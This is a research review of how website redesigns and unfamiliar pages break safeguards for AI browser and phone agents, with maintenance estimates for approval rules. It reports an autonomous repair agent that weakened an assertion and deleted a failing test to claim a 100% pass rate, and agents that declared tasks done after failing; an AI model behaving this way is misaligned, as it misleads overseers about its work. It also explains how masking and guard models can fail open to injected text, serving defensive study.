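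A repair can also meet this standard without using the right element. If it clicks the wrong link and the click succeeds, it still counts, and the test may fail later or not at all. The 83% for o3 therefore isn't comparable with Vista's 81%, for which researchers judged each repair by hand.

o3 is now an old model, and newer ones would very likely get past more of the failed steps. But a better model doesn't make this standard more informative. A higher score could come from a better understanding of what the test was for, or from greater skill at getting any script to run.

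### Passing by checking less

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes how a prototype of this kind worked without human involvement. It tested a large business application with several hundred interactive elements on each screen. One language-model agent decided which features to test, others planned the tests and wrote them for Playwright, and another revised any test that failed. The revised test ran again, up to a limit of 16 attempts.

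Lee analysed 300 consecutive reports from 126 days. The tests fell into ten groups, which Lee calls scenario families. In seven families, all the tests eventually passed, after an average of 4.4 rounds of repair. Only one of the ten families passed at the first attempt. Across 113 consecutive reports, the system produced no tests that could run, even though it kept planning new ones and trying to repair them.

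In one family, the fourth round of repair changed an assertion like this:

```js
expect(value).toBe(5)        // before
expect(value).toBeTruthy()   // after
```

The first line requires the value to be exactly 5. The second accepts almost anything except zero or an empty value, so it would pass if the page showed 4 or 500. In another family, one navigation test kept failing. The system deleted it at the seventh attempt, and the final report gave a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests.

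Both changes are false repairs that meet the definition of convergence, so seven in ten is better read as an upper limit on the share of families the system actually repaired. Lee attributes the problem to the feedback, because the repairing agent learned only whether the test passed. Weakening a test can make it pass, as with the flaky test at Uber.

Lee also found six locators and commands that the system had made up, including test hooks that did not exist in the application and labels that the model had guessed. Most such mistakes stop a test with a timeout, but Lee notes that an invented locator can also match the wrong element without raising an error.

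Lee concludes that a person should approve any change to an assertion or to the set of tests. It is sensible to treat these changes differently from a new locator, which changes how a test finds something rather than what counts as correct. But an assertion has a locator too, and a repair that points it at a different number on the page changes what the assertion means without changing its wording, so Lee's rule could miss it.

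This evidence comes from one prototype, and a different system might make false repairs more or less often. The two examples show that such repairs can happen when passing is the only goal, but not how common they are.

### Who approves a repair

Software companies now sell repair of this kind as "self-healing". UiPath offers a Healing Agent for its RPA bots, and Playwright has included a "Healer" agent since version 1.56. According to a guide from Augment Code, which sells AI tools for programmers, when a locator fails, the tool usually searches the current page for the intended element using other attributes, accessibility roles or visual clues. It then continues the run and logs the new locator. According to the guide, this fixes locators that no longer match the page, but not application faults or timing problems.

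Anyone choosing a self-repairing tool needs to know when a person can reject a repair. WATER shows its suggestions after trying them in the test, while Vista prompts the user before running the repaired step. If a tool repairs a step, continues and logs the change, it has already acted by the time anyone reads the log. This delay matters more for a bot working on live records than for a test on prepared data.

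A tool that starts a repair only when a locator finds nothing will miss cases where the locator finds the wrong element. It would repair AddressBook's login button but leave the company's name in the nickname field. Vendors' success rates for their own tools don't establish how often this happens, especially if they count a repair as successful whenever the script runs again.

### Repairing a safeguard

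An approval rule is harder to repair automatically than a test, partly because it raises no error when it breaks. WATER starts when a test stops, but software that repairs approval rules would first need to detect that the agent is on a checkout page, where the button the rule applies to should be.

Checking the repair is even harder. Repair software can rerun a test it has repaired. A pass is weak evidence that the test checks the right thing, as Lee's examples show, but rerunning does catch repairs that leave the test unable to finish. If a rule has moved to the warranty button, the agent keeps working, purchases go through, and the log shows nothing unusual. If the repair software counted every finished task as a success, it would favour rules that never interrupt the agent. Deleting the rule would score perfectly, like the deleted test in Lee's study.

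The harm from a wrong repair depends on the type of safeguard. If a repair moves a broken approval rule to the wrong button, the user is hardly less protected than before, although the owner may believe that the rule works. A wrong repair to a list of permitted controls does more harm, because it permits a control that nobody chose. It therefore makes sense to let software repair approval rules on its own and report the changes, but to require a person's consent before it adds to a list of permitted controls.

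Approval rules also have an advantage over tests because they can cover several elements at once. When five locators disagree, a test has to choose one element to click, but an approval rule can require the user's approval if the agent's target matches any of the five. In the trials of voting, this would have covered the right element as often as a perfect choice among the locators, missing 7% of the elements in the open-source applications and 24% on the popular homepages. With Similo, the rule could cover the two or three highest-scoring candidates, which in the example would include both "Complete purchase" and the warranty button. Covering more elements means the user has more requests to read. A list of permitted controls can instead allow a click only if all the locators agree. This would block more harmless clicks, but an error in a single locator would not be enough to allow a click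 on the wrong control.

For an approval rule, the closest equivalent to rerunning a test is a trial purchase. A script fills a basket and clicks the purchase button, and the owner checks that the approval request appears before the order is sent. To avoid a real purchase, other software can block the browser's order before it reaches the shop, using the kind of check that Meng and colleagues built. If the browser tries to send an order before an approval request has appeared, the rule is broken. The script must not find the button with the rule's own locator, because if that locator pointed to the wrong element, the script would click the wrong element too. It could instead use an agent that looks for the control that completes the purchase, since that is the agent the rule is meant to stop from buying without permission.

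## AI agents and their safeguards tested on changed or unfamiliar pages

Some safeguards have a model read the page instead of searching it with a locator. Such a safeguard won't fail to find a match because `#place-order` was renamed, but the model can still misjudge an unfamiliar page. Researchers have tested agents on different designs of the same websites, and safeguards on unfamiliar websites and apps. None of the studies below tests the same safeguard before and after a real redesign, so the evidence on how redesigns affect safeguards is indirect.

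### What a safeguard has to recognize

The simplest safeguards check only a site's address. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that protects browser agents from text written to mislead them. One of its checks rejects any click that would take the agent off the application's own site. A new page layout doesn't affect this check, but an address doesn't show whether the agent is reading reviews or placing an order.

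Other safeguards look for particular elements, as Sharma and Grossman's file for Outlook's calendar does. Secure-CUA does too, relying on 231 hand-written entries for four applications to find the parts of a page that strangers may have written. These rules use CSS selectors, so they can break like any other locator.

A guard model can instead judge an action by what the page seems to mean. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained models to rate the risk of an agent's next action. Some of these models use the accessibility tree and the target element's code, while others use a screenshot with a box around the target. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) trained a guard for phone apps that uses both text and screenshots.

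| What the safeguard recognizes | Example | A change that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Site address | Secure-CUA's check on leaving the site | The shop moves its checkout to a payment company's site |
| Particular elements | Sharma and Grossman's Outlook file; Secure-CUA's masking rules | A developer renames a label or a class |
| Text, code or accessibility tree | Text versions of WebGuard | New wording no longer suggests what the button does |
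| Screenshot | Screenshot versions of WebGuard | A new icon or layout makes the button look like something else |

A guard model makes some mistakes even on an unchanged page, so a redesign may raise its error rate without breaking any specific part a developer could identify. Like a broken approval rule, it produces no error message when it misses a purchase.

### The same sites in six designs

In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. The earliest versions imitate the early web, where a search box might sit at the bottom of the page and long articles had no table of contents. Version 5 imitates current design, with icons for search controls and pop-up advertisements in the shop. Version 6 uses a minimal layout for the encyclopedia and news site and the interface of an older research environment for the shop.

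The tasks and the data stay the same in every version, so any difference in results comes from the interface. The 231 goals make 1,386 tasks across the six versions. Ishmam and Marino set aside 768 of these tasks for training, which leaves 103 goals per version for testing, so one percentage point in the results for each version is about one task.

People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every version. The agents did much worse because they ran on small open models (4 to 12 billion parameters), which are far weaker than the models behind current commercial agents. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of two models that were not trained on these sites. A marked screenshot has numbered labels on the elements.

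| Model and input | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, marked screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B, HTML | 13.3 | 12.6 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B, accessibility tree | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
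| Gemma-3 12B, marked screenshot | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B, plain screenshot | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.1 |

Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents are more vulnerable to design changes when they rely on images. Qwen's results support this. With marked screenshots, it did eight times as well on version 4 as on version 1, while with the accessibility tree its best result was only 1.4 times its worst. Gemma's results are less clear, because they varied least across versions with plain screenshots. Qwen could do almost nothing with plain screenshots, so only Gemma's results are useful for that comparison.

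None of these agents had learned one version before meeting another. The table therefore shows that some designs are harder than others, but not that change itself does harm. The training experiments come closer to that question. Here are the results for Qwen-3 4B, which read the accessibility tree and learned from recordings of a stronger agent's successful runs:

| Trained on | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
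|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 raised the agent's score by one point on that version but lowered it by nine on version 5. On versions 3 to 6, the trained agent did worse than the same model with no training. By contrast, Llama-3.1 8B could complete hardly any tasks without training, so training on version 1 helped it on every version, but it still did much better on version 1 (18.1%) than on version 5 (7.1%).

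The agent trained on five versions also did well on version 6, which it had never seen. But five versions supplied about five times as many training examples as one, and Ishmam and Marino found that results with this training method rose roughly in line with the number of examples, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the variety of designs and how much from the additional examples.

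When Ishmam and Marino trained agents on version 6 and then retrained them on version 1, the agents got worse at version 6. A guard model could have the same problem if its owner retrained it on a shop's new design while the shop still showed the old one to some customers. This is an inference, because the experiments tested only agents.

### Agents on disturbed pages

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) disturbed pages in more specific ways. They generated ten working websites, including a shop, an email program and a file manager, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Each agent attempted every task once on the undisturbed site and once under each of six disturbances, making 1,043 attempts per agent. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly. The table gives the average for eight models.

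| Disturbance | What happens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 54% |
| Noise | The code contains split text, hidden or decoy elements and altered attributes | 50% |
| Chaos | Elements change size, angle and position | 46% |
| Failure | Clicks and text entries fail at random, 35% of the time | 46% |
| Pop-up | Windows interrupt the task | 43% |
| Double click, with notice | Some single clicks stop working, and the page explains this | 31% |
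| Double click, no notice | The same, without an explanation | 26% |

The "noise" condition most resembles the renamed attributes and rearranged trees that break locators, and the agents scored only four points lower under it. They wrote a new selector for each click from the current page, and could use screen coordinates if selectors kept failing. An id changed since last month would not affect such an agent, but it could stop an approval rule from working.

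The double-click conditions were much harder for the agents. Over 96% of runs in these conditions included the same action at least twice in a row, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. The human participants completed every task in every condition. However, a real shop is unlikely to start requiring double clicks, so these two results provide little evidence about ordinary redesigns.

The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which all have much stronger successors, so the same disturbances might affect current agents far less.

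Agents also reported success after failing. An agent ended its run by declaring the task done or impossible, and Bai and colleagues compared these declarations with the actual results. The agents claimed more successes than they achieved even on undisturbed sites, and up to 5.3 times as many in the double-click conditions.

This weakens one advantage of safeguards that fail closed, which is that the user notices the missing order. If the agent reports that it placed the order, the user may find out only when nothing arrives. Counts of blocked clicks should therefore come from the safeguard's log, not the agent's reports.

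### A guard on unfamiliar websites

WebGuard tests safeguards themselves, using a dataset of 4,939 actions from 193 websites. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that change something, then rated each action's risk. Searching a site or opening a page is safe. Low-risk actions, such as adding an item to a basket, have small, reversible effects on the user alone. High-risk actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account, have serious or irreversible effects or affect other people.

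The guard has to predict the risk level before the agent acts. If the level is above a limit that the user has set, the agent pauses, and the user can approve, reject or change the action. Zheng and colleagues trained several guards on 1,982 actions and tested them on four other sets. These are the results for the most accurate guard, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots:

| Where the test actions came from | Actions | Correct risk level | High-risk actions caught |
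|---|---|---|---|
| Sites used in training | 495 | 86.7% | 83.2% |
| New sites in familiar subject areas | 650 | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| New sites with few visitors | 143 | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| New subject areas (social media and entertainment) | 1,669 | 75.2% | 66.8% |

The guard did no worse on new sites than on those it had trained on. It caught slightly more of the high-risk actions on the new sites, but each set seems to contain only about 120 of them, so the difference could be chance. The guard did much worse in a new subject area, where it missed one high-risk action in three, compared with one in ten on new sites in familiar areas. Zheng and colleagues consider even one miss in twenty intolerable for payments and legal commitments.

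Without training, the same model caught at most 22% of high-risk actions in any set. OpenAI's o3 caught between 26% and 51%, depending on the set and on whether it read text or a screenshot. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones would probably do better without special training, but WebGuard's results can't show by how much.

The guards that read text had a different weakness. On new sites in familiar areas, the 7-billion-parameter text guard still caught 87% of the high-risk actions, but it assigned the right risk level to 64% of actions, down from 79% on sites it had trained on. According to the published rates, it rated more than a third of the safe actions on the new sites as risky. Several untrained models also did worse with text than with screenshots on these sites, so the way the sites were built may be part of the problem.

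This seems to conflict with the TimeWarp results, where agents that read text were usually steadier across designs. But the tasks differed, because an agent has to find its way through a site over many steps, while the guard sees one page with the target already marked. Zheng and colleagues also found that untrained guards were usually more accurate with text, and that screenshots did better only after training. So there is no good basis yet for choosing between text and screenshots by how well they will handle future design changes.

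Some of the guard's mistakes came from the words on a button. In one false alarm, a model rated a click on "Checkout" as high-risk because the word sounded final, although the click didn't place an order. In another, it gave the same rating to an intermediate step of a US passport application, which has no legal effect until the last click on "Submit". Letting through a harmless-sounding button that places an order would be more dangerous, but Zheng and colleagues' discussion of errors contains no such example.

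### Why an unfamiliar site is only a stand-in

A guard's results on new sites don't show how it would do on a familiar site after a redesign. A new site differs from the training sites in almost everything, while a redesigned shopping site usually still sells the same products and keeps much of its wording. A guard may therefore do worse on new sites than it would on a familiar site that has been redesigned.

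But tests on new sites can also understate how much a site change harms a guard, because a guard has no outdated expectations about a site it has never seen. A guard that learned on one shop that the green button in the corner places the order may keep looking for that button after the shop starts using a different one. The agent trained on version 1 of the TimeWarp sites did worse on later versions than an agent with no training. A test on new sites would not reveal this problem.

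The new sites in WebGuard also came from the same period as the training sites. In 2025, most shops had a basket, a checkout and an order button with a fairly predictable name. A guard that learned these conventions can apply them to a new shop, but it may work less well if the conventions change on all sites over several years. The designs in TimeWarp cover such a period, but Ishmam and Marino did not test safeguards on them.

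### "Send", "Continue" and "Confirm"

In MobileGrail's training data, whether a tap is labeled unsafe can depend on whether it completes an action or only leads to the next screen. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Daniel 30 dollars, and the agent selects the wrong person. It enters the amount and taps "Send", which opens a confirmation screen, then taps "Confirm", which sends the money. The training data label only the "Confirm" tap as unsafe. The guard may block the agent as soon as it selects the wrong person, but must block it by the "Confirm" tap.

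A button's label doesn't always show whether tapping it completes the action or opens a confirmation screen. In Dropbox, "Delete link" opens a confirmation screen, but "Share" shares the file immediately if the user has already chosen a recipient. Whether a button asks for confirmation can also differ between versions of an app. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't want their guard to memorize which apps ask for confirmation. They don't count it as a mistake if the guard rates an unauthorized tap on "Send" as unsafe and a confirmation screen then appears.

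The training labels came partly from a language model that was instructed to treat the button names "Review", "Continue", "Next" and "Proceed to confirmation" as signs that another step follows. A guard is marked wrong if it rates a tap on one of these buttons as unsafe when the tap only opens the next screen, but it may still block the tap if the agent is already doing something unauthorized.

The labels for completed violations don't rely on wording, which makes this less risky than it may sound. The researchers built or adapted 32 apps and recorded what each tap changed. If "Continue" had sent the money in one of them, the record would have shown it. The risk comes later, when the guard has learned from these apps that "Continue" is usually harmless and a real app then drops its confirmation screen, so that "Continue" completes the payment. Zhang and colleagues didn't change any on-screen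 labels to test this, so their results don't show how often the guard would miss such a payment.

A different experiment shows that the guard's judgment depends on more than wording. The researchers took 35 pairs of steps in which the agent does the same thing, once with the user's permission and once without. A version of the guard that kept notes on what the user had authorized judged both steps correctly in 22 pairs. Without the notes, it did so in only 7. The difference can't come from the button, because the action is the same in both steps of a pair. Even with the notes, the guard misjudged at least one step in 13 pairs.

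The final guard, which has about 2 billion parameters and can run on a phone, let 20.3% of violations through. It also interrupted 15.7% of harmless tasks at least once. Like WebGuard's best model, it did about as well on new apps as on familiar ones, correctly identifying and blocking 76.0% of violations on the new apps and 76.7% on the others. But 22 of the 32 apps were imitations built by the research team, so the new ones may have resembled the training apps more than real apps would.

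Size probably explains some of the misses. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much larger cloud model, missed only 3.4% of violations when Zhang and colleagues gave it detailed instructions with examples. However, it had also generated most of the smaller guard's training material, which may have given it an advantage in this test.

### Checking the page again before each click

Secure-CUA is more cautious and stops whenever the page has changed. It first covers the parts of the page that strangers may have written. One model then writes a short program that chooses the next action, and another finds the target on the covered page. Immediately before the click, the software checks that the address, the covered areas and their positions, and the screenshot still match the page on which the decision was based. It also confirms that the target still exists and suits the action, for example that the agent can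 type into a text field.

If anything differs, the software rejects the step without clicking, and the agent starts again from the current page. This should prevent mistakes like the one on Agoda, where a list disappeared just before the script clicked.

This check would not detect a redesign completed before the agent arrived, because it compares only the page at the agent's decision with the page at its click. Detecting that redesign would require comparing the page with an older stored copy, as suggested earlier for approval rules.

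The rules that hide untrusted text have the opposite weakness. One rule hides forum comments by looking for their class name. If a developer renamed the class, the rule would fail open, leaving the comments visible, and a hostile one could reach the model that chooses the agent's actions. Seip and colleagues avoid this by starting with the whole screen covered. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that software could find the untrusted areas automatically, but used hand-written rules in their tests.

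The main test of Secure-CUA used 400 tasks on four websites, with three models and five attempts each, for a total of 6,000 runs. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of the tasks on average, compared with 55.12% for an ordinary agent, and took about three times as long. Results varied widely between models. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA did better than the ordinary agent on all four websites, but with Claude Opus 5 it did up to 13.4 percentage points worse on individual sites. These models are much closer to current ones than the models in the other browser-agent studies covered here.

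It is harder to determine how much rejected steps hinder the agent. Each one uses up one of the agent's 50 attempts per task, but Choudhary and colleagues don't report how many steps the software rejected. The small drop in completed tasks includes the effect of these rejections along with every other effect of the design. The researchers also used fixed copies of the test websites, which they restored before each run. A live shop with rotating banners and changing stock levels would probably trigger more rejections.

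The researchers also tested an agent that writes one program for the whole task in advance and can't revise it, and it completed 13.17% of the tasks. Part of the gap may come from the older model that wrote its plans, but an agent that commits to a plan before seeing the pages has much the same difficulty as a recorded test.

A safeguard can also check what a click did. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) presents Veer, which protects shopping agents from deceptive pages. If a shop has added an unwanted warranty to the basket, an agent can click the correct "Checkout" button and still buy the warranty. Veer plans how to remove the warranty, finds each control again on the live page before using it, and checks afterwards that the page changed as expected. If it didn't, Veer stops and makes a new plan.

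In 315 tests on deceptive shopping pages, Veer reduced the share with an unwanted outcome from 37.5% to 0.3%. The share of completed tasks also fell, from 47.6% to 41.0%, but the benchmark specifies no safe way to finish 90 of these tests. In the other 225, the share of completed tasks rose from 50.2% to 57.3%. The tests did not cover redesigned pages, but a safeguard that checks the basket's contents should depend less on button names, and it could detect when a familiar button starts to buy something different.

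### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would run a safeguard on a set of pages, then run the same unmodified safeguard after the site's owner had redesigned them. It would count missed actions and false alarms both times. None of the studies above does this, perhaps partly because suitable websites are lacking. Ishmam and Marino knew of no earlier test environment that offered several versions of the same sites and tasks.

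Their shop would be a good place to start testing guards. It gives a confirmation code after each completed order, so a researcher could tell in each of the six versions whether a click had bought something or a guard had stopped it. However, the versions imitate web designs from different periods, and most real redesigns are smaller than a jump from the early web to the present.

The apps built for MobileGrail would allow a more precise experiment. Because the researchers can see what each tap changes, they could rename "Confirm" to "Continue", change nothing else, and count how many more unauthorized payments the guard let through. They could then remove the confirmation screen as well, to measure separately how much the guard depends on the label and on the usual order of screens.

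The method researchers used on the Mind2Web tests would also work for testing safeguards that use locators. Someone could write approval rules for the purchase buttons of a hundred live online shops, check that each rule works, and leave them unchanged for six months. A person would then have to find the real purchase button on every site and check whether the rule still recognized it.

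## How much upkeep a set of interface-dependent safeguards would need

None of the studies so far followed a set of safeguard rules for months and counted how many stopped working. The best substitute is the second run of tests on 120 live websites, which gives a rough breakage rate for a single rule. From that rate, one can estimate how many rules would be broken at any time and how much work it would take to keep that number low.

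### Two hundred rules, left alone for six months

Suppose an operator lets a shopping agent use 200 online shops and writes one approval rule per shop, with a single locator to recognize the purchase button. Two hundred rules is a modest total, since a safeguard can need many entries for a single site. Choudhary and colleagues wrote 18 entries for a forum, 24 for a shop, 66 for GitLab and 123 for the shop's administration pages, just to mark content that strangers may have written. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, needed 15 to 30 selectors per site for the same purpose on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit.

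In that run by Zhang and colleagues, 22 of 120 tests survived about six months. With *n* independent steps per test, the formula given earlier turns this into a survival rate *s* for one step:

*s* = (22/120)^(1/*n*)

Zhang and colleagues don't report *n* for these tests, but 8 to 15 seems reasonable. Tasks in their source data average 7.3 actions, and they chose longer ones. Each test has roughly 20 lines, but some lines do things other than the task's actions, such as opening the website.

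| Steps per test (*n*) | Chance that one locator survives six months | Rules out of 200 that stop matching |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81 | 38 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 31 |
| 15 | 0.89 | 21 |

So between one rule in ten and one in five would silently stop working within half a year.

### What regular checks would change

If rules break at a constant rate, a broken rule goes unnoticed for half the interval between checks on average, and then stays broken until somebody repairs it. For *N* rules with a breakage rate λ, a check every *T* and a repair delay *R*,

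rules broken at any moment ≈ *N* × λ × (*T*/2 + *R*)

With *n* = 10, λ is about 0.028 per month, so the 200 rules would have 5.7 breakages a month, or 68 a year. If the operator repairs each rule as soon as a check finds the problem, these are the average numbers of broken rules:

| Time between checks | *n* = 8 | *n* = 10 | *n* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| One week | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
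| One day | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

If the agent spreads its purchases evenly over the shops, monthly checks would leave about 1.4% of purchases without an approval request, and weekly checks about 0.3%.

Slow repairs can cancel this gain. Each week of delay adds 1.3 broken rules, twice the average number that weekly checks leave. An operator who checks weekly but takes two weeks to repair a rule would have about 3.3 broken rules on average, more than one who checks monthly and repairs at once. Suspending the agent's purchases at a shop as soon as its check fails would help. The agent would miss some orders until the rule was repaired, but it couldn't buy there without approval.

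### Where the estimate could be wrong

Incidental interface updates and fragile locators accounted for 74 of the 98 test failures, and the other 24 failures had nothing to do with locators. Reducing the breakage rate in proportion, to 74/98 of its value, lowers the number of broken rules (for *n* = 10) from 31 to 24. Counting the 24 unrelated tests as survivors would lower it to 18, which is too low because a test that stopped at a new pop-up may also have had a broken locator further on.

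Other errors make the estimate of 31 too low. The tests ranged from 6 to 59 lines, and some of the 22 survivors probably passed because they were short, so a calculation based on one typical length predicts too few failures. The steps are also not fully independent. In the extreme case, where one change always breaks every locator on a site, a single locator would fail as often as a whole test, and 163 of the 200 rules would stop matching. The true number is probably much closer to 31, but the data don't show how close.

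How often all the rules work also depends on whether they break together. Suppose the 200 rules covered 20 websites, with ten rules each, and each website's rules always broke together. If each rule broke as often as before, the average number of broken rules would stay the same, but the operator would see ten breakages at once about every eight weeks. With weekly checks, all 200 rules would work 94% of the time, compared with 56% if they broke independently. During the other 6%, the agent would usually have no working safeguard on one website.

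Purchase buttons may also change at a different rate from the average control. A shop may leave a button alone because customers know it, or run an A/B test, which shows different versions to different visitors, because a small change might increase sales. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists A/B tests, translated pages and layouts that adapt to the screen among the ordinary variations that break selectors. A rule may therefore work for one customer and fail for another on the same day. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests only in Chrome, at one screen size.

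Rules also age at different speeds. In network security, *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that a rule last updated in 2014 was still helping to detect incidents. That rule looks for domain names associated with the Zeus malware, so changes to a screen's design can't break it. Breakage rates also varied widely among the replayed applications. If the estimate is right, an operator with 200 rules would record about 34 breakages in the first six months. That would be enough to replace the estimate with a better one and to identify the shops that need more frequent checks.

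### Checking that a rule still fires

A fall in approval requests is a useful sign of a broken rule at a shop where the agent buys every day, but not at one where it buys twice a year. The trial purchase suggested earlier, in which software holds back the order, works at both. It should also confirm that the approval request describes the right order. The trial should include a harmless control, such as the search box, and confirm that using it triggers no request, because a rule that matched every control on the page would otherwise pass. If the safeguard uses a list of permitted controls, the check would try one that is not on the list and confirm that the safeguard blocks it.

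Some shops will block the automated visitor, as several websites did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The operator should then record the rule's state as unknown, not as a pass. Some checks will also fail even though the rule still works, for example because a page loads slowly. If 1% of checks fail this way, running 200 checks once a week produces two false alarms a week, alongside 1.3 rules that have actually broken. Running them daily produces 14 false alarms a week for the same 1.3 broken rules, and people may begin to ignore the alarms, as developers do with flaky tests. Software can safely repeat a check that never reached the purchase button. If the check reached the button and no request appeared, the software should alert the operator even if the next attempt works.

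None of the papers on agent safeguards discussed so far describes a routine like this. Meng and colleagues encourage developers to test thoroughly and monitor the system's behavior, but they don't propose a schedule or a test to check that a rule fires.

The closest precedent is browsers that dismiss cookie notices automatically, because they too rely on selectors for other companies' websites. Mozilla's *Add maintenance test wrapper for validating Cookie Injection and CSS Selectors* proposes testing the selectors for each supported site and confirming that the notice disappears. The proposal was still open three years after it was filed. In DuckDuckGo's version of this software, a rule can include its own test steps to confirm that the visitor has opted out. The upkeep recorded in DuckDuckGo's *Releases*, the project's change notes, includes fixes for existing rules, support for another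 version of a consent product, more rules for individual sites, and a monthly update of coverage data.

Approval rules need such a test more than cookie rules do, because a broken approval rule gives the user no visible sign. When a cookie rule breaks, the notice usually stays on the screen, where the user can see it and complain.

### The cost of the work

If each repair takes 30 minutes, including a review and another check, the 68 repairs would take 34 hours a year. Checking 200 rules by hand at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours, or about 870 hours a year if done weekly. Both times per task are guesses, but the gap is so large that automating the checks would save far more time than speeding up the repairs.

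Zhang and colleagues recommend a dedicated maintenance budget for tests, "e.g., 15-20% of testing effort", so that repairs aren't unexpected. They did not measure working hours and don't explain how they chose the range. It also doesn't transfer directly to safeguards, because an operator may have no testing effort on which to base a percentage. A better starting point is to multiply the number of rules by their breakage rate and the time per repair. The advice to budget for repairs in advance still applies, especially since frequent small repairs seem to take less work than rare large ones, as Alégroth and colleagues found at Saab.

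The budget also needs a named owner who receives the alarms and has the authority to suspend purchases at a shop. The owner should report how many checks ran as well as how many rules failed, because the federal audits found required checks that nobody had carried out for years.

People also have to review repaired rules, since a repair can get a script running again without making it do its job. Brave's browser team uses a language model to find cookie notices, at a cost of cents per crawl. According to Brave's *Cookiecrumbler*, people still confirm or adjust the suggested rules before they go live, because a bad rule can break a website.

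Seip and colleagues automated part of the review for their masking system. A language model first writes the rules that uncover trusted parts of a page, without seeing the text. It then sees the text and may delete rules but not add any. On 160 sample screens, the rules left six pieces of strangers' free text visible before this last step and none afterward, while the share of trusted content that stayed hidden rose from 55% to 62%. Writing and reviewing the rules for one page used less than a fifth of the input of a single agent task, so new rules take little computation and most of the upkeep is people's time. The same restriction would suit other safeguards, with automated review able only to tighten rules and a person approving any change that loosens them.

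Exceptions need review as well. If a rule raises too many false alarms, its owner may exclude the cases that cause them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) traced such exclusions through nine years of SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. Maintainers added 5.4 exclusions for every one they withdrew, and 87% were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long when they narrowed the collection's only rule for an attack technique. The paper describes the exclusions it examined as considered responses to real problems, but maintainers had no signal showing which were risky. Setting each exception to expire, for example after a year, would force somebody to look at it again.

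### Blocking pages that no rule recognizes

An operator can avoid silent failures by blocking purchases wherever the safeguard doesn't recognize the page. Seip and colleagues measured what a strict version of this costs. Their system hides everything that no rule uncovers, while the system by Nikolić and colleagues hides only what its rules list. Seip and colleagues had the same two language models write both kinds of rules, and compared the results on web pages:

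| | Strangers' free text left visible | Trusted content hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Hide everything except listed regions | 0% | 56% to 77% |
| Hide only listed regions | 37% to 44% | about 5% |

Nikolić and colleagues got much better results for their own method, using a different model. On three websites, its selectors missed between 0% and 8.5% of the groups of elements. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the team counted groups of similar elements instead of individual ones and used a narrower definition of untrusted content. Still, in both tests, model-written rules failed to hide some text.

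The strict approach also prevented agents from finishing many harmless tasks. Of 99 tasks on purpose-built websites, an ordinary agent completed about 91% and the protected one about 50%. Hidden content explains only part of the drop, because the system also does not act on information it cannot verify.

A shopping safeguard could block much less, for example only purchases at shops where the checkout no longer looks familiar. If it blocked purchases only when the purchase button's locator failed, weekly checks with prompt repairs would leave an average of 0.65 shops out of 200 blocked, the same as the earlier number of unprotected shops. The real number would be higher, because a test for an unfamiliar page also reacts to changes that don't affect the button. Even so, blocking seems likely to cause little disruption if the operator checks often, and much more if the operator rarely does.

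How well the rules work also depends on how the software recognizes a page. Seip and colleagues choose rules by the pattern of the page's address, so all posts in a forum share one set. When they applied a set to other pages with the same pattern, no free text from strangers became visible, but when they applied it to a different kind of page on the same site, 4.8% of that text became visible.

### Actions that websites declare themselves

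Outsiders can't maintain rules for the whole web this way. Nikolić and colleagues cite an estimate that 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic. At 15 to 30 selectors per domain, that would require 45,000 to 90,000 selectors, and 7,000 to 14,000 of them would break every six months at the rate estimated for *n* = 10. Nikolić and colleagues therefore prefer that website owners label their own pages, since owners know which parts display other people's content.

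Website owners could also publish a list of what their site can do. Meng and colleagues wrote such a list by hand for 51 GitLab functions, matching each to the request that the browser sends. The list needs an update whenever the site's developers add a function, change its parameters or move its address, but the developers are the first to know about these changes.

WebMCP is a proposed browser feature with a similar aim. It lets a page offer "tools", functions that an agent can call directly instead of guessing what a button is for (Google, 2026). A shop could offer a tool called `place_order`, and a safeguard could require approval for every call to it, whatever the button looked like.

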